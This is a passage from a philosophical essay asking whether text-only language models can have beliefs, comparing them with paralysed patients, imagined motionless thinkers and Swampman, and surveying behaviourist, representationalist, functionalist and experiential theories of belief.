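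People, too, can learn about something from words alone, as well as by perceiving or handling it (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*). Someone who has only read about skiing may misjudge how much work the torso does and still believe, correctly, that skiers need snow. Likewise, a model's poor ratings for movement are evidence of a gap in what it represents about bodies, but they do not show that it has no beliefs about the weather.

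## Whether the cases of inert thinkers carry over to language models

A text-only language model has no muscles, and on some theories that alone rules out belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, points out that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model never could. The inert thinkers suggest a reply:

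1. Some beings with no motor output have beliefs.
2. So motor output is not necessary for belief.
3. So a text-only model's lack of motor output does not show that it lacks beliefs.

The cases of inert thinkers do not show that text-only models have beliefs. Even if belief does not require muscles, it may require other things that language models, like stones, lack.

The first premise can also mean either that a being can have beliefs while it has no motor output, or that a being can have beliefs without ever having had any. The case of the paralysed volunteers supports only the first claim, because they lacked motor output for just an hour or so. A conclusion about language models requires the second, because a language model has never had motor output. No known person is an example. Some imagined beings are, such as weather watchers that were never mobile, but their inventors simply stipulate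 that they have beliefs.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions much as people do. They include a quick version of the argument, saying that having a mind can't require walking on two legs, chewing, touching things or speaking aloud, because many people do none of these. This refutes the view that a believer must have a particular bodily ability. An opponent could still say that a believer must have, or have had, *some* bodily ability. The completely locked-in man with the implant is good evidence that a believer needs no usable bodily ability now, but he had used his body for decades, so his case doesn't show that a believer could always have lacked one.

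### Language models as brains in vats

The view that models lack something because they do not act appears in *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023), which called the language models of the time "no more than the Brain in a Vat". The paper begins with a saying of the Chinese philosopher Wang Yang-Ming, that those who "know" but do not act do not yet know. It objects that a model cannot connect its words with things, and that the model learns only from what people feed it and not by trial and error.

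To support the second complaint, they described an experiment in which children work out which objects are "blickets", the ones that make a machine light up and make a sound when placed on it. Children who tried many combinations were notably better at predicting what would happen if an object were added or removed. In a simplified computer version from 2022, learning programs, including some based on language models, did worse than crude search strategies.

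The comparison with a brain in a vat does not fit either complaint well. Ma and colleagues themselves describe people in the vat world as eating, working and interacting with their surroundings, so those people could experiment with simulated blickets. The complaint about words fits poorly because Putnam's vat came about by chance and nobody connected with it had ever seen a tree, whereas many of the people who wrote a language model's training text had. The blicket results are evidence about how creatures learn and about the programs of 2022, but they do not show that a being that learned about blickets in some other way would have no beliefs about them.

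### The objection from history

A better objection is that all the real inert thinkers have a history of acting, and this history may be what makes their states beliefs. How strong this objection is depends on the kind of history in question.

Suppose belief requires that the thinker has acted at some point. The volunteers and patients have all acted, and even the children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy have acted a little. Strawson's weather watchers moved about when they were young. Swampman has done nothing when he first appears, and a pure thinker has acted only in thought. A text-only model has acted only if producing text is a way of acting.

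Past action helps to explain how a woman acquired her beliefs about umbrellas. But if a model acquired similar beliefs by reading, it would still have them even though it had never acted, unless past action is part of what belief is. Anyone who thinks it is must deny that the newly created Swampman believes it is raining as he runs for cover. Believing does not seem to require a particular past in the way that remembering does. Swampman cannot remember his wedding, however vividly he pictures it, because he was not there.

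Schwitzgebel holds that a thinker's causal history does not matter, unless the thinker needs a certain history to have the right dispositions. He imagines a friend with an unusual inner architecture who "schmelieves", rather than believes, that plaid dungarees are hideous. The friend recoils from them, never buys them and thinks less of people who wear them. We would want a word for what this friend shares with ordinary believers, and Schwitzgebel thinks that word would be more useful than "belief" in the narrow sense. The same reasoning seems to apply to a friend with an unusual past. It supports attributing belief to a language model less strongly, because the friend also *feels* revolted.

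A history of acting could instead mean that the thinker was *able* to act. Avicenna's floating man meets this condition although he has never moved, because nothing is wrong with his muscles. If producing text is acting, a model meets it once its developers attach a program that picks tokens. But it is hard to see why a past ability should matter if it was never used, since the thinker learned nothing from it. At most it suggests that she is still ready to act and that something is masking her readiness, which is a fact about the present.

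The objection is stronger if it concerns ancestors. Every human being, including a person who has never controlled a muscle, descends from creatures that acted, but Swampman and language models do not. This matters for Millikan because, on her view, natural selection gave people's belief-forming mechanisms their function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory which relies only on evolution will struggle to account for what language models can do, and raises the question of whether learning or design could play the same role. It cites the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that a new Swampman's states would not represent anything definite at first but denies that the relevant functions must come from evolution. Even human beliefs seem to need something more than ancestry. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions the problem of creatures whose evolutionary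 history did not involve the things they represent. People who have beliefs about chatbots are an example, because chatbots played no part in human evolution.

If ancestors matter because selection gave a mechanism its function, any other process that gives a mechanism a function should matter too. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three such processes from Shea's work: natural selection, helping an organism or system to persist, and learning from feedback. In the remaining kind of history, the results of a thinker's own outputs have shaped it. Everyone with a normal childhood has this history, and Swampman starts to acquire it when he burns his mouth. A model trained by reinforcement learning also has it.

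A model that has only been pretrained is a more doubtful case, because pretraining may select its states only for predicting text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that Patrick Butlin doubted for this reason whether language models' outputs could be meaningful. It adds that Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model might acquire functions that involve the world during use, from the examples in a prompt. These functions would presumably last no longer than the conversation.

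The objection from history therefore faces a difficulty, because many models have, at least in part, the kind of history most clearly connected to what a state represents. To exclude those models, the objector has to insist that a thinker needs ancestors or a body, and then explain why training cannot play the same role.

### Are text-only models inert?

One could also make the opposite objection, that language models are poor examples of inert thinkers because they produce so much output. Cappelen and Dever argue that anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and that speech acts are actions. If so, a chatbot is more like Bauby, who dictated a book by blinking one eyelid, than like a weather watcher.

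This objection makes the argument from inert thinkers unnecessary for language models, but it does not support the claim that models cannot have beliefs. If producing text counts as acting, then models act, and anyone who denies that they can have beliefs must explain why a believer's actions have to be bodily. Otherwise, models are inert in the relevant sense, and the cases of inert thinkers bear on them.

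A language model's text might be like a locked-in patient's spontaneous blinks, which are output but are not actions and express no beliefs. The model would then resemble neither Bauby, who blinked to communicate, nor a weather watcher, who produces no output. The text is far more complex than a blink, but something can be complex without being an action, as a snowflake is.

A closer parallel to paralysis would be a chatbot that engineers have muted. They give it a weather report and ask it what to pack, but hide its reply from everyone. If the program still feeds each token back into the network, the chatbot can work through a long chain of reasoning that nobody reads, much as a paralysed woman can talk silently to herself. If the engineers also turn off this feedback, the network produces one set of probabilities for the next token and then stops.

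In either case, it would be odd to say that the chatbot had a belief about the rain only while people could read its replies. The cases of the paralysed volunteers suggest that muting a chatbot would not destroy any beliefs it had, though they do not show that it has any.

Cappelen and Dever describe a simple way a model might form beliefs. Roughly, training makes the model inclined to say something, and the model believes it because of that inclination. Muting the model would leave the inclination in place. But the account reverses the usual order, in which a person is inclined to say that it is raining because she believes it. The account also seems to attribute too many beliefs to models. A model asked for a horoscope is inclined to write that Leos will find love this week, but few people would say it believes this.

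### Why we credit a patient with beliefs

When we say that a motionless patient believes it is raining, we usually have two reasons that do not depend on what she is doing. She had beliefs before she lost the ability to move, and she has a human brain. Paralysis removes the evidence of her movements but leaves these two reasons, neither of which applies to a language model.

The tests that detect awareness in such patients also depend on the patients' resemblance to other people. To interpret a patient's scan, Monti and colleagues had to know what happens in healthy people's brains when they imagine playing tennis, and nobody doubted that the healthy people understood what they were asked to do. Researchers have no equivalent comparison group for language models, because there is no model that everybody agrees has beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues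 that researchers who look for beliefs in a model's internal states still need evidence from its behaviour.

Language models produce plenty of behaviour, and Cappelen and Dever think it is enough to show that they have beliefs. They reason that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They treat the answers as evidence of belief, not as what belief consists in, so they can accept that weather watchers have beliefs. They even allow that there may be creatures whose knowledge could be discovered only by combining philosophical analysis with MRI scans. They think humans are not such creatures, but the man who answered questions about his father by imagining tennis was very nearly one.

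They compare doubts about models to doubts about Jones, a man found standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. This is a fair reply to philosophers who merely imagine a mindless machine that talks. It is less convincing when there is a specific rival explanation, just as the knife would be weak evidence against Jones if he turned out to be an actor on a film set.

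The rival explanation for what language models say is their training. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, observes that people constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their writing will produce similar sentences whether or not it has any. In his example, a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that was running a vending machine business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body to clothe, unlike the man with the implant who asked for "no shirts but socks".

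Shevlin uses this argument against taking models' reports about *themselves* at face value. It is weaker against beliefs about other things. A student may have learned the capital of Mongolia from a textbook, which explains how she came to believe it, but her belief is still needed to explain why she answers correctly. The case for belief is also stronger if a model does more than repeat familiar text. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn one at random. It put the chance of red at 99.9%. When they added that the drawn marble was small, it lowered the figure to zero. This looks like changing one's mind in response to evidence, although exercises like this are common in textbooks.

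*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a model's various outputs can be predicted from a single underlying set of beliefs. It concludes that ascribing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction, but grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. The tests covered only one-off decisions.

Some researchers also mean less by "belief" than philosophers do. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word for whatever guides a model's response, which is "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies how models choose actions in a simple grid world, likewise uses "belief" as an operational description of behaviour and internal states. Evidence for belief in this sense is not by itself evidence that a model takes anything to be true.

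### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. For imagined thinkers, "stipulated" means that the only reason to think they have beliefs is that the story says so. "Motor commands" are signals that a brain sends, or tries to send, to muscles.

| Case | Present output | Motor commands | Own past action | Ancestors that acted | Independent evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
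| Paralysed volunteer | None | Yes, blocked at the muscle | Yes | Yes | Reports after recovery |
| Locked-in patient | Eye movements, blinks | Yes, mostly blocked in the brainstem | Yes | Yes | Answers by eye code |
| Man who answered by imagining tennis | None that anyone had found | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Correct answers in a scanner |
| Completely locked-in man with an implant | No usable movement | Probably | Yes | Yes | Messages he spelled |
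| Child with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy | Eye movements, sounds, weak limb movements | Yes, but few reach the muscles | A little | Yes | Answers in tests |
| Person who has never controlled a muscle | None | Possibly | None | Yes | None so far |
| Super-super-spartan | Normal, except that pain never shows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary behaviour |
| Strawson's weather watcher | None | None | Yes, when young | Probably | Stipulated |
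| Weather watcher that was never mobile, nor were its ancestors | None | None | None | None | Stipulated |
| Recently removed brain in a vat | Movements of a simulated body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Had beliefs before the operation |
| Lifelong vat brain that arose by chance | Movements of a simulated body | Yes | In the simulation only | None | Stipulated |
| Cortex isolated by surgery | None | None that can reach a muscle | Yes, as part of a whole brain | Yes | None; its activity resembles deep sleep |
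| Newly created Swampman | Normal behaviour | Yes | None | None | Behaves like a believer |
| Floating man | None, though able to move | None needed | None | None | Stipulated |
| Pure thinker | None | None | In thought only | None | Stipulated |
| Thinker/talker | Language | None | In language and thought only | None | Stipulated |
| Text-only model after pretraining alone | Text, when someone runs it | None | Predictions only | None | Text and internal states, both disputed |
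| Text-only chatbot after reinforcement learning | Text | None | Yes, if producing text is acting | None | Text and internal states, both disputed |

Only the two text-only models and some imaginary thinkers have neither motor commands nor ancestors that acted. The cases with good evidence of belief therefore differ from a language model in ways that might matter, and there is no evidence from the imaginary thinkers that resemble it more closely.

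### How theories of belief apply

Most theories of belief allow that a completely paralysed patient believes it is raining. They differ more over a weather watcher whose species has never moved and a text-only chatbot trained with reinforcement learning. Many theories that support attributing beliefs to one of these two count against attributing them to the other.

Theories that emphasise behaviour tend to favour the chatbot over the weather watcher. On Stalnaker's account, the patient has the belief if paralysis only masks her readiness to act, and the weather watcher does not have it. The chatbot may have it, provided that writing counts as acting and that it has desires for its beliefs to serve. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a looser behaviourism, which requires only that a difference in mental state make some discoverable difference to how one is disposed to behave. A chatbot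 that adds an umbrella to its packing lists after reading a wet forecast passes this test more easily than a weather watcher, which never acts.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that language agents and related systems could have beliefs according to almost all the theories it considers. Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. A text-only chatbot has fewer ways to act, so the conclusion may not extend to it.

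Unlike a weather watcher, a chatbot produces plenty of behaviour for interpretationists to interpret, but that behaviour may not form a coherent pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Raphaël Millière that standard training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests may each pull the output in a different direction. If the resulting behaviour is not coherent, no set of beliefs and desires explains it well.

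Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representationalists may find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. On their view, the ability to move matters only indirectly. The patient and the weather watcher can both have a representation of rain that they use in reasoning. To believe that it is raining, the chatbot needs one too, and that representation must play a stable part in producing what the chatbot writes.

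Some representationalists set further conditions on belief. Shevlin describes an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum on which evidence against a belief makes the believer uncomfortable, and beliefs grow stronger over time if left alone. The patient presumably still meets these conditions, but a chatbot probably does not, since its weights do not change between conversations.

For functionalists, the answer depends on how much of a belief's usual role involves action. Lewis's proposal excludes a species of weather watchers because none of them ever acts, but it might include chatbots. If producing text counts as action, a chatbot could have a state that plays the right role in its own population. Teleosemantics can also give the chatbot a stronger claim to belief than the weather watcher, if training gives the chatbot's states functions that involve the world. The weather watcher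 could have such functions only by learning from the results of its mental actions. A version of the theory that requires ancestors that acted excludes both.

Theories based on experience lead to the opposite conclusion. Strawson, Smithies, and Horgan and Tienson can all accept that the weather watcher believes it is raining, because it has the right conscious thoughts or feelings. On their views, the chatbot has beliefs only if it is conscious. It is the weather watchers' rich inner life that makes it plausible that they believe anything, and people doubt this more than anything else about a chatbot. Weather watchers are therefore of little help to someone who wants to show that language models have beliefs.

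Schwitzgebel counts both behaviour and experience towards belief. He calls his view superficialism because the deeper machinery behind a being's dispositions does not matter to whether it believes. He cites weather watchers as a case where paralysis probably excuses the missing behaviour. On his view, a being with no experience could be at best a borderline believer. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his additions do not revive dispositionalism.

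For machines that may not be conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*", which leaves experience out. A model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often relies on this when it is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies it or writes as if it did not know;
- it draws obvious conclusions from it;
- all this stays fairly stable unless the model receives evidence to the contrary.

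He judged that the models of early 2025 met this standard for widely known facts such as this one, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and changed its answer to cobalt. He expects people eventually to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, which would change the meaning of "belief". This prediction is plausible, but such a change in usage would not show that chatbots had beliefs in the sense in which the paralysed patient has them.

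Shevlin suggests that we stop treating whether language models have beliefs as a yes-or-no question. He proposes that they may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. He thinks belief is a relatively "shallow" concept, which people apply without knowing how a being works inside, whereas nausea is tied to particular bodily processes. He also thinks belief varies by degree in several ways, such as how a state responds to evidence, how widely the thinker uses it in reasoning and how much feeling it involves. Human beliefs already vary like this. Someone's religious convictions may be lasting and emotional, unlike her belief about where she left her glasses.

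On this approach, the patient's belief that it is raining is close to an ordinary belief, except that she cannot act on it. The weather watcher's belief responds to evidence and involves a lot of feeling, but never guides behaviour. The chatbot's state connects with a very wide range of topics and guides what it writes, but it may involve no feeling and usually disappears with the conversation. A chess program's "beliefs" are much more limited, because they concern only the game.

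This describes the differences well and explains why people disagree about chatbots more than about patients. But it does not set a limit on how far a state can depart from ordinary belief and still be a belief. Shevlin also sets aside whether models are conscious and whether their states are about anything. Someone who thinks a chatbot's states are not about rain will not accept that the chatbot believes, even slightly, that it is raining.
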